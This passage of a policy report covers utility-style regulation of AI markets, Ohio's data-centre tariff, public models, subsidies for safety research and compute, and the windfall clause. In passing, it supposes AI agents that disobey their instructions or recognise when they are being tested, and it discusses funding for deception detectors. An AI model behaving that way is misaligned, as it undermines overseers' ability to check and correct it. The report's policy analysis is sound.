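A common carrier must serve all customers on the same terms. The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish their rates and forbade them to favour particular shippers. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply such duties to every layer of the AI industry beneath the applications, starting with scarce chips. Korinek and Vipra give an example of unequal access to models: OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage.

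A duty to serve everyone can conflict with safety. Developers need to turn away customers who want to launch cyberattacks, and giving infrastructure operators early access is deliberately unequal. A law would need exceptions for such cases, and a dominant company could abuse those exceptions to refuse a competitor. Enforcement is also difficult because victims may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

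Regulators traditionally let power companies charge prices that cover their operating costs plus a fair return on their investment. This keeps prices near average cost, but gives companies a reason to overinvest and little reason to cut costs. Many regulators therefore set a price cap for several years and let the company keep what it saves. If AI chip prices were capped below the market price during a shortage, someone would have to decide which buyers go without. A developer could easily evade a cap on the price per token by having its model use more tokens for each task.

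The Hepburn Act of 1906 imposed **structural separation** on US railways by barring them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a rival's. Narechania and Sitaraman think the most useful separation in AI would be between cloud computing and the layers above it. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications, and it could give its own models the best terms. A ban on owning both kinds of business is easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check who owns what.

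Separation can raise prices when both businesses have market power. Suppose the $2 cost of each task in the earlier example is entirely for cloud computing. A monopolist that owned both the cloud and the model would charge customers $6 per task. If two separate monopolists owned them, the cloud company would maximize its profit by charging the developer $6, and the developer would then charge customers $8. Customers would buy half as much. Korinek and Vipra list avoiding this double mark-up as a benefit of integration. The double mark-up is a smaller concern where developers compete closely, because none of them can add much to the price.

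**Interoperability.** Telephone companies have to connect calls to one another's networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switch. The equivalent for AI would be a common way for software to connect to different models or clouds. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, already requires cloud companies to help customers leave and is due to ban most charges for leaving from January 2027.

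The table extends these ideas, and the public competitor, to each layer.

| Layer | Equal access | Price control | Separation | Public competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers sell scarce chips to all lawful buyers on the same terms | Regulator caps the maker's profit margin | Chip makers may not own AI developers | State-owned chip factory |
| Cloud computing | Providers publish uniform prices and serve all lawful customers | Regulator caps rental prices | Cloud companies may not own AI developers | Public data centre that sells computing power |
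| Models | Businesses get the same version at the same time and price | Regulator caps the price of a standard task | Developers may not compete with the applications they supply | Publicly funded model |
| Applications | An assistant gives rival services the same treatment as its owner's | Regulator caps prices where one product has no substitute, such as a diagnostic tool | An assistant's owner may not sell the products it recommends | Free public tutoring or advice service |

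### Ohio's data-centre tariff

An electricity tariff in Ohio protects the public from AI companies as customers of a utility. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved it in July 2025 for the power company AEP Ohio. New data centres that need more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less. This requirement lasts up to 12 years, including an initial period in which their demand builds up. They must also prove that they can afford the payments, and pay a fee if they leave early.

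Under the rule, a data centre that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses only 60 pays for 85. Other customers could then have to cover the cost of only 15 unused megawatts, rather than 40.

The tariff also seems to have discouraged speculative requests. Before it took effect, developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30,000 megawatts, some of it probably for projects they were also planning elsewhere. By autumn 2025 the total had dropped to about 13,000, though some of the requests that disappeared may have been for worthwhile projects that moved to other states.

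Households are still exposed to other costs. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of growing demand from data centres. The tariff covers capacity that data centres reserve but don't use, so it cannot prevent increases caused by their actual power use. Power lines can also last for decades after a 12-year commitment ends.

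### Publicly funded models

A public competitor can restrain private companies without setting their prices. In the 1930s the US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose cheap electricity gave the public a price to compare with what private utilities charged. In the worked example, a public body that offered an equally good model at $3 would force the monopolist to match that price or lose its customers.

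Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most developed public models. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Training the larger version took about six million hours of chip time on a public supercomputer. At a commercial rate of $2 to $3 an hour, that would have cost $12 million to $18 million, not counting staff, failed experiments or data preparation. Other public models have had similar or smaller budgets. The Netherlands gave €13.5 million to its GPT-NL project, and French public bodies contributed computing power worth about €3 million to BLOOM, a 2022 model.

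Apertus is free to download, and its makers also published its training data and methods, which suits researchers, public offices and companies that have to show where their software came from. The training data leaves out material from websites that had objected to its being used for training, and covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers Apertus to business customers, and the non-profit Public AI lets anyone use it online. Nobody can count all its users, because many run it on their own machines.

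At its release, Apertus was roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 3 from 2024, so it can do little to hold down the price of the most capable models. Private open-weight models already do more to limit prices. Apertus is valuable mainly for providing what the market undersupplies, such as open training data and support for languages with few speakers. A public model at the frontier would cost far more, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that it would succeed, because private investment is already enormous and skilled researchers are scarce.

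Narechania and Sitaraman put more emphasis on a public cloud, which would serve people whose aims differ from those of private companies. They warn that a government that merely rents machines from the largest cloud companies would entrench them. They also suggest a customer-owned cooperative. If the monopolist in the example belonged to its customers, its $9 billion profit would go back to them, so they would gain nothing by overcharging themselves.

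### Objections and replies

Critics mainly fear that price control would discourage investment. In the worked example, a price of $3 covers the cost of a model that succeeds. But if half of all models fail, a developer spends an average of $14 billion for each success and has to charge about $4.60 to recover it. A regulator that let developers recover only the cost of successful models would stop investment altogether. Regulators could also include the cost of failures, but they would struggle to tell reasonable risks from waste.

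Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that some market power is useful. They read work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as showing that innovation is greatest when companies face real competition but can still profit from an advance. A market with a few leaders and imitators several months behind may be close to that ideal. Goldstein and Salib therefore recommend doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

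This is a strong objection to licensing a single AI company and fixing its prices, but Narechania and Sitaraman mostly propose rules that make room for competitors. They argue that such rules encourage innovation by businesses that depend on the dominant firm. The history of the US telephone monopoly partly supports this. In 1956 the Bell System had to license its existing patents free of charge, and a 2020 study by Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation based on those patents increased, mainly among young and small companies. Innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, where Bell still controlled the market. This is evidence for separation, since access to Bell's technology did not help companies that also needed access to its customers.

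Price rules would also go out of date quickly. If the price of economy models keeps halving every 1.1 years, a cap initially set at the market price would be more than six times the market price three years later. Equal-access and separation rules don't require a price forecast, and neither does Ohio's tariff, which is based on a share of the capacity a data centre chooses to reserve.

A more lasting danger is that regulation outlives its purpose. By the 1920s trucks were competing with US railways, and in 1935 Congress responded by extending regulation to trucks. Officials then kept new trucking companies out of the market, which protected the existing ones, until Congress removed most of these controls in 1980. AI companies could similarly persuade a regulator to set access or quality rules that a newcomer could not afford to meet.

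Narechania and Sitaraman reply that if regulators wait, companies that become dominant will have the money and influence to block regulation. They also argue that the industry's basic structure is stable even though its products change quickly. That was a fair description of chips and cloud computing in 2024, but less so of models, where the leader's market share has since fallen sharply.

A government could respond to both dangers with rules that apply only under certain conditions. Equal-access duties might begin if one developer stayed more than a year ahead of its rivals while holding over half the market, and lapse when others caught up. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly imposes duties on online platforms above thresholds for size and number of users. The hard part would be measuring the lead, since the estimates for open-weight models already range from three months to ten.

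## Subsidies for safety research and computing power

Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost a company $10 million to develop. The method would save the company $4 million and, once published, would be worth another $20 million to rivals and the public. The company would lose $6 million by developing it, so it doesn't. A grant of slightly more than $6 million would make the work profitable, and society as a whole would be $14 million better off.

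A tax on harm would be less effective than a grant at getting developers to share detection methods. The tax would make every developer want such a method, but helping rivals would not reduce the inventor's own tax bill, so the inventor would still have reason to keep the method secret or charge for it. A funder can require the inventor to publish the method as a condition of the grant.

A tax and a subsidy can give a company the same incentive to take its own precautions. If testing cuts a model's expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, it is worth $50 million to the developer under either a tax equal to the expected harm or a $50 million payment for testing. But a developer that tests pays $50 million under the tax and receives $50 million under the subsidy. A company whose product earns only $30 million would therefore leave the market under the tax but stay under the subsidy,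 even though the remaining expected harm exceeds its profit.

According to Tsoy, audits and fines need no extra public money but reduce profits and may slow AI adoption, while subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the taxpayer's expense. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) models technology races and concludes that punishing unsafe developers can slow them down but can also suppress innovation, whereas rewarding safe developers may speed up development while keeping it safe.

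### Grants, prizes, purchase promises and tax credits

A grant pays researchers before they have results, so the funder bears the risk of failure. This suits basic research, where nobody can define success in advance. A prize pays only for success, and the funder doesn't have to guess who will achieve it. But entrants need money to live on while they work, and the organisers have to define success precisely. The US defence research agency DARPA could define it precisely in its contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, because it planted the flaws itself. In the August 2025 final, the entrants found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, and the winning team received $4 million.

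In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that does not yet exist or that nobody yet makes in large amounts. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children. However, suitable vaccines were already close to completion in 2009, so the case is weak evidence of how well such commitments work for inventions that are still far off. A government could promise to buy a monitor that catches AI agents disobeying their instructions, but it would need to test the monitor in a way that the agents could not recognise as a test.

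A tax credit refunds part of what a company spends on research and lets the company choose the projects. It is quick to administer, but it gives firms a reason to relabel other spending as research. In a 2021 study of a Chinese tax break for research, Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling accounted for about a quarter of firms' reported research spending. A credit for AI safety would be especially easy to abuse, because much of the work that makes a model follow users' instructions also makes it sell better.

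Governments can also give researchers free or cheap compute. This helps universities, which often cannot afford to run experiments on large models. The effect on safety is harder to predict when the recipients are companies competing to build the most capable model.

### A model of compute prices and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analyse a race in which each developer decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Developer *i* produces performance *p* and safety *s* according to

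$$p_i = B_i X_{p,i}^{\beta_i}, \qquad s_i = A_i X_{s,i}^{\alpha_i}\, p_i^{-\theta_i}$$

where *X* with the subscript *p* or *s* is the compute that goes into each. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each task, and β and α measure how quickly results grow with compute. The exponent θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is zero, a more capable model is no harder to make safe.

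A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of the total performance. Its safety level is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a level of 9 means a 90% chance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and the chance that none does is

$$\sigma = \prod_j \frac{s_j}{1+s_j}$$

The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses *d*. With compute at a price of *r* per unit, a developer's expected payoff is

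$$u_i = q_i\,\sigma - r\,(X_{p,i}+X_{s,i}) - d_i\,(1-\sigma)$$

In another version only the winner can cause a disaster, for instance because only its model comes into wide use.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations algebraically, so they used a computer to find the sets of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. They repeated this for many values of the parameters. Their four results are therefore patterns that held for all the values they tried, rather than proofs.

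**One price for everyone.** When developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. In the paper's example, α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is a θ of 1. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by

$$2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

Suppose two developers each start with a safety level of 9, which makes the total risk of disaster 19%. If cheap compute leads both to double their spending on performance and safety, the risk rises to 22% when θ is 1.5 and falls to 16% when θ is 0.5. A general compute subsidy could therefore raise or lower the risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly with size, but findings about polite refusals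 may not apply to preventing disasters.

If a subsidy makes one developer's compute cheap enough, the chance of disaster falls towards zero, because rivals can hardly compete and the developer can put most of its effort into safety. A smaller subsidy often raises the chance of disaster, because rivals can still compete and the favoured developer spends more on performance. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wants a more capable model for its own sake would keep improving performance even without rivals. The policy would also deliberately create the kind of dominant company that utility-style rules are meant to restrain.

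Jensen and colleagues also compare two developers, one of them twice as productive at improving performance, and let the government halve the price of compute for either. When θ is moderately high, it is better to subsidise the stronger developer, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one, because both are then willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to take risks. When θ is very high, the safest policy is to subsidise neither.

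A careful developer is one that believes safety is hard to achieve. In the paper's example, the careful developer knows that the true value of *A* is 10, while its rival thinks the value is higher and so believes safety is easier than it is. If the rival is only slightly too optimistic, subsidising the careful developer can leave the world less safe than giving the rival the same money. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is always better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster.

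The reason is that a subsidy makes the careful developer more likely to win but also puts the rival further behind, and the rival may respond by neglecting safety. The following two cases use invented figures to show how one effect can outweigh the other. In both, the subsidy raises the careful developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points and lowers the rival's safety by ten points.

| Rival | Subsidy | Careful developer wins | Its model is safe | Rival's model is safe | Chance of a safe outcome |
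|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less careful | No | 50% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Slightly less careful | Yes | 60% | 95% | 75% | 87% |
| Much less careful | No | 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Much less careful | Yes | 60% | 95% | 30% | 69% |

When the two are nearly equally safe, it matters little which one wins, so the rival's reaction has the larger effect, but which one wins matters most when one is much safer than the other.

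This result fails if any developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster, because a reckless developer is then dangerous even when it loses. It compares two ways of spending the same money, so it doesn't show that either is better than spending nothing. It also depends on what "careful" means. If the careful developer is the one that would lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the other, which cuts corners more readily under pressure and so gains more when the pressure is relieved. A government would find it hard to tell which situation it was in, since any developer can claim to take safety seriously.

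### When compute subsidies are worth their cost

Compute subsidies can also aim to make products better and cheaper. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analyse a market in which one provider owns a general model and two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants, pay to adapt it with their own data. The provider first sets separate fees for adapting the model and using it. The firms then decide how much data to prepare, and finally set their prices. More data improves the product, but the provider's compute cost and the firm's cost of preparing data both rise with the square of the amount.

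When the government pays a share of the compute cost, the provider charges less for adapting the model, so firms use more data and their products improve. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, always rises. It rises by more than the subsidy costs only if compute and data preparation are cheap enough and the subsidy rate isn't too high. When either compute or data preparation is expensive, firms add little data even with the subsidy.

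The table applies their formulas to a market with moderate competition on both price and quality. The cost of preparing data is the same in every row. Compared with the first row, compute costs twice as much in the middle row and six times as much in the last.

| Compute cost | Consumers' gain per $100 of subsidy, at a 20% rate | At a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $115 | $108 |
| Medium | $102 | $91 |
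| High | $79 | $64 |

The provider also gains between $66 and $95 per $100 in these examples. If a government counts that profit as a benefit, the subsidy is worthwhile in all six cases. But taxpayers may object to enriching a company that already has no competitor. The firms that adapt the model can lose, because better products lead the provider to raise its fee for each use.

Falling compute costs should make compute subsidies more worthwhile over time. Qian and colleagues recommend these subsidies for healthcare and finance, where data is expensive to prepare, but their own proof shows that subsidies are least likely to repay their cost in such fields. Their analysis also leaves out harm to people other than customers.

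### Compute vouchers in Chinese cities

China has gone furthest in subsidising companies' compute, mostly through vouchers from local governments. One scheme, worth 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year, belongs to a single development zone, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (Beijing E-Town). Qian and colleagues wrongly attribute it to the city government. According to the zone's guide to compute vouchers for the first half of 2026, it refunds up to 30% of what an organisation pays to rent AI chips, to a maximum of 20 million yuan a year. Five organisations claiming the maximum would exhaust the budget. Applicants must rent from an unrelated supplier, which prevents a company from inflating its bills to itself, and auditors check the accounts.

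Shenzhen's scheme is larger. The city set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for two years from December 2024 for developing and training models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). Under the rules of Shenzhen's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (2026), a voucher covers up to half the cost of a computing contract, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan. The city pays only after the supplier has done the work and submitted evidence of what the customer trained. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's measures to expand AI applications (2025) say that the city and its districts together may cover a company's entire rent for up to a year.

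Beijing E-Town and Shenzhen subsidize compute whether a company uses it for safety or performance. Shenzhen requires recipients to follow China's rules on research ethics and security, but offers nothing extra for safety work. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, these subsidies are price cuts for many developers at once, which increase safety only if θ is low.

There is little evidence of what the vouchers have achieved. Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* describes their effectiveness and take-up as unknown, and reports that some Chinese data centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity. Vouchers may help fill those centres. An analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* pointed out that they do less where advanced chips are scarce. If suppliers have no more chips to rent, a subsidy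 mostly lets them charge more. Jiangxi province's voucher rules, which took effect in August 2026, require officials to evaluate results every year, according to the Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission (2026).

### Public funding in Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain's Alignment Project funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, reports a total of £27 million for 60 projects in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an average of £450,000 each. More than 800 applicants competed for the money. The funders include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute first announced that another round would open in the summer. It now says on its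 page on *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other grants.

The institute has also given 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public services from AI risks, according to its announcement *Strengthening AI Resilience*. These sums are small by the industry's standards. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, roughly half of what Shenzhen budgets each year for developing and training models.

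In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a package of about £600 million, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes as aimed largely at health and security threats. The package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million in credits for using their models in this biosecurity work. Credits cost a developer with spare capacity less than their face value, and they make researchers dependent on companies whose products they may need to criticise.

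In 2023, the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems, some of it from the charity Open Philanthropy. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The tender paid for tools the regulator needs rather than open-ended research.

Governments spend far more on computing power for research. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 advanced chips. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027 on supercomputers and "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and researchers access to them. In 2024 the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives research teams access to computing power, data and models from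 government agencies and companies. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version.

These machines serve many kinds of research, and some train public models, so their budgets are a poor measure of spending on safety. They still help safety research, because academics who want to check a developer's claims need enough compute to repeat the experiments. The alignment grants are too recent to judge by results. Many researchers have applied for them, but the number of applicants doesn't show how many have good ideas.

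### Crowding out, subsidy races and faster AI

Public money crowds out private money when it pays for work that companies would have done anyway. If a $10 million grant leads a developer to cut its own safety budget by $8 million, the public has bought only $2 million of extra research. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed studies of research funding in general in 2000 and found that about a third reported public money replacing private money. The risk is greater for work that a company needs for its own products than for research that mainly benefits others.

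The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* therefore asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without its grant, and accepts only universities, research bodies and non-profits. Applicants know better than officials whether the work would happen anyway, but a university has no product launch that would force it to do the work. Crowding out can also happen through salaries. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that US government spending on research and development had significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, so part of that spending bought no additional research. Higher pay may attract more people into the field, but training them takes years.

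A subsidy race occurs when governments bid against one another for the same companies. Suppose two cities each offer $20 million to a company that would have built a data centre in one of them without any subsidy. The winning city spends $20 million on a data centre the country would have had anyway. Something similar seems to be happening in China. Sinolytics, a consultancy, counted six districts that launched subsidies for the AI agent software OpenClaw within one week. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* reports that President Xi Jinping rebuked local officials as incentives for AI multiplied and overinvestment grew.

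Competition to fund published safety research would be much less wasteful. If Britain and Canada each pay for a different method of detecting deception, both countries can use both methods. The more likely problem is that each country waits for the other to pay. A joint fund like the Alignment Project helps to solve this.

Safety research can also speed up the development of more capable AI. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model. The method helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race. The UK government promoted the Alignment Project partly by arguing that solving alignment would remove a major barrier to AI adoption. Supporters of subsidies can reply that companies would have found such methods eventually, and that the alternative is to deploy systems that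 nobody can control. Funders can also favour work with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous behaviour.

Even generous funding may not compensate for a fast race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies race while putting 5% of their compute into safety. Raising that share to 25% for every company lowers the chance to 53.6%, whereas a common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1%. These figures are not forecasts and depend on assumptions, including that half of normal safety learning needs time rather than dedicated compute, so five times as much safety compute makes learning only about 60% faster. Subsidies would look more effective if extra compute could replace time more easily.

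Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give developers cheap compute in return for a fixed level of safety. Such a contract would prevent a developer from spending the whole subsidy on performance, but somebody would have to check how the developer used its own compute. Without that check, a developer that received $100 million of compute for safety could move $100 million of its own safety compute to training.

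## What a windfall clause would require of a company

A company that signs a windfall clause pays little or nothing unless its profits become enormous, whereas safety rules, taxes and subsidies cost somebody money from the start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A company would treat its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and share everything above that equally among all of humanity. Bostrom thought signing would cost almost nothing, because any given company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

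O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed this suggestion into a contract in *The Windfall Clause*, a report they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They disclosed that OpenAI had helped fund the report and employed its lead author. They do not claim to be sure that companies should adopt the clause.

### The terms

Any organisation that builds or uses AI capable of earning a windfall could sign a windfall clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies. The other party to the contract is a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Companies should sign before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall.

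The payment depends on a company's profit for the year as a share of gross world product, the total yearly economic output of all countries. Profit means income before income tax, including the income of subsidiaries. A body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for world output. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the proposal, described a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The numerical test is easier to apply because no court has to decide what counts as a breakthrough or which part of the profit came from AI.

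The formula has six aims:

- **Transparency.** Outsiders can easily check what a company owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity.** The thresholds rise with the world economy, so that a profit that is unremarkable in a much richer future doesn't count as a windfall.
- **Adequacy.** The payments are large enough to make a difference to problems such as mass unemployment.
- **Pre-windfall commitment.** Small payments begin early, which tests the system and makes it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.
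- **Incentive alignment.** A company always keeps part of any extra profit.
- **Competitiveness.** Companies that sign can still compete with those that don't.

The suggested formula works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060. The OECD projected that world output that year would be $268 trillion (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

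| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **$5 trillion** | **$488.12 billion** |

A company with $5 trillion in profit would give away just under 10% of it, which is more than the total Americans gave to charity in 2018, about $428 billion. Bostrom's version, with a ceiling of $1 trillion, would take $4 trillion, but the company would then have no financial reason to earn more than the ceiling.

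Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the total payment doesn't jump when profit crosses a threshold. A company whose profit is exactly 1% of world output pays 0.9% of that profit, and one whose profit is 10% of world output pays 18%. O'Keefe and colleagues present the brackets as an illustration and suggest that companies with better prospects might agree to lower rates, since the same promise costs them more.

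### The cost of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what the promise costs a company when it signs. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. If the windfall were certain, the present cost would be $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of it costs $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor in 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million, adjusted for inflation. They conclude that the clause would cost only about 60% more than Gilead's donations.

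The calculation contains a mistake. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1. The two methods give these results, in billions of dollars:

$$\sum_{t=41}^{\infty} 488.12 \times 0.9^{t} = 64.9 \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=41}^{\infty} \frac{488.12}{1.1^{t}} = 107.9$$

Multiplying by 0.9 equals a discount rate of 11.1%, and the small difference from 10% compounds over 41 years. With the correct formula, the cost at a 1% chance is $1.08 billion, 160% more than Gilead's gifts. If the first payment came a year later, in 2061, the cost would be $981 million, or 137% more.

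The 10% discount rate is probably also too high. Companies' costs of capital normally include expected inflation, but the payments are in 2010 dollars, which exclude it. With 2% inflation, the equivalent rate excluding inflation is about 7.8%, which raises the cost of a 1% chance of a windfall to about $3 billion, or seven times Gilead's gifts. A large technology company could still afford that, but the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, and even more on how likely and how distant the windfall is.

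### The brackets applied to 2026

In 2018 the only company in a paying bracket was the oil producer Saudi Aramco, whose profit of about $111 billion was 0.13% of world output. AI has since pushed Nvidia's profit past the threshold. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecast put world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, so payments would start at a profit of $123.6 billion, or 0.1% of that output. An error of a few trillion dollars in the forecast would move this threshold by only a few billion.

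The clause counts profit before tax, which operating income matches more closely than net income does. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Four such quarters would come to $310 billion, and the company would owe 1% of the amount above the threshold, or about $1.9 billion. That is less than Nvidia returned to its shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in an average week of that quarter.

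Nvidia's net income over its three most recent quarters was $183 billion, already above the annual threshold. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, its operating income was $130 billion, close to the threshold. The 20% rate would begin at a profit of $1.236 trillion, about four times Nvidia's current annualized profit. Its operating income more than doubled in a year, and two more years of such growth would bring it to that level, though its customers may not be able to keep increasing their spending so fast.

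Anthropic would owe nothing under a windfall clause because of its losses. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Such charges usually arise when the shares gain value, which makes the notes worth more. Most of the loss that would exempt Anthropic may therefore have come from a rise in its value that also made its owners richer.

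A clause triggered by profits takes effect late. Shareholders can sell their shares for a fortune years before the company earns the profits the buyers expect, and a company that spends all its revenue on growth may not reach a paying bracket for a long time. Profits may also end up with a supplier rather than the developer. If the AI developers had all signed the clause and Nvidia had not, the distributor would have received nothing from Nvidia's profits. The advantage of waiting for profits is that the company has money to pay with, and nobody pays based on a share price that later collapses.

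O'Keefe and colleagues consider a trigger based on a company's market value instead. Managers would find it harder to hold down market value artificially, because shareholders would object. A company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit, but it could do so in new shares. Another possibility is to target the owners. Bostrom's later *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* mentions an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, which could apply to shareholders even if the company had made no profit.

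### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of a US company can legally promise billions of dollars to outsiders, even though they have to act in the interests of shareholders. The argument relies mainly on the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who were properly informed, had no personal interest in the decision and rationally believed that it would benefit the company. The benefit can be intangible, such as goodwill among customers, employees or governments.

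Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable in size. Their guide is the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10% of a company's taxable income. Under the suggested brackets, a company would exceed 10% once its profit passed about 1.9% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing rather than the eventual payment.

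The clause has been compared to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. In 2005 Facebook gave its head, Mark Zuckerberg, options on 120 million shares at six cents each. Investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million earlier that year. When he used the options in 2012 and 2013, he made more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd payment for work done in 2005, but nobody knew then what the shares would be worth, and the options were legal. The comparison supports judging a promise by what was known when it was made. It is less useful for deciding whether this particular promise is worth making, because options give a manager a reason to raise the company's value, while a company has to recover the cost of a windfall clause through goodwill.

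In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that courts had upheld corporate philanthropy in all seven cases in which shareholders had challenged it, but the details make this record less impressive. Two of the cases that the 2020 report lists were friendly suits, in which both sides wanted the same result. Another was about a baseball club's decision not to play at night. The Delaware case closest to the size of a windfall payment was about an oil company's gifts to a museum for the art collection of the company's chief executive. The objectors put the gifts at up to 17% of the company's net income, and the defence put them at 7%. The courts approved a settlement without deciding which figure was right.

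The legal argument is weak mainly because it relies on windfalls being improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that signing could breach directors' duties if a windfall were imminent. The table shows the expected cost of the promise at a 10% discount rate for different dates and probabilities, with the yearly payment fixed at $488 billion.

| First payment | 1% chance of a windfall | 10% chance of a windfall |
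|---|---|---|
| 41 years after signing | $1.1 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 10 years after signing | $20.7 billion | $207 billion |

A board that signed in 2026 could hardly assume the top left figure, because Nvidia is already in a paying bracket and leading developers tell investors that transformative AI may be only years away. A company that says this in a prospectus will struggle to persuade a court that a windfall is too remote to matter.

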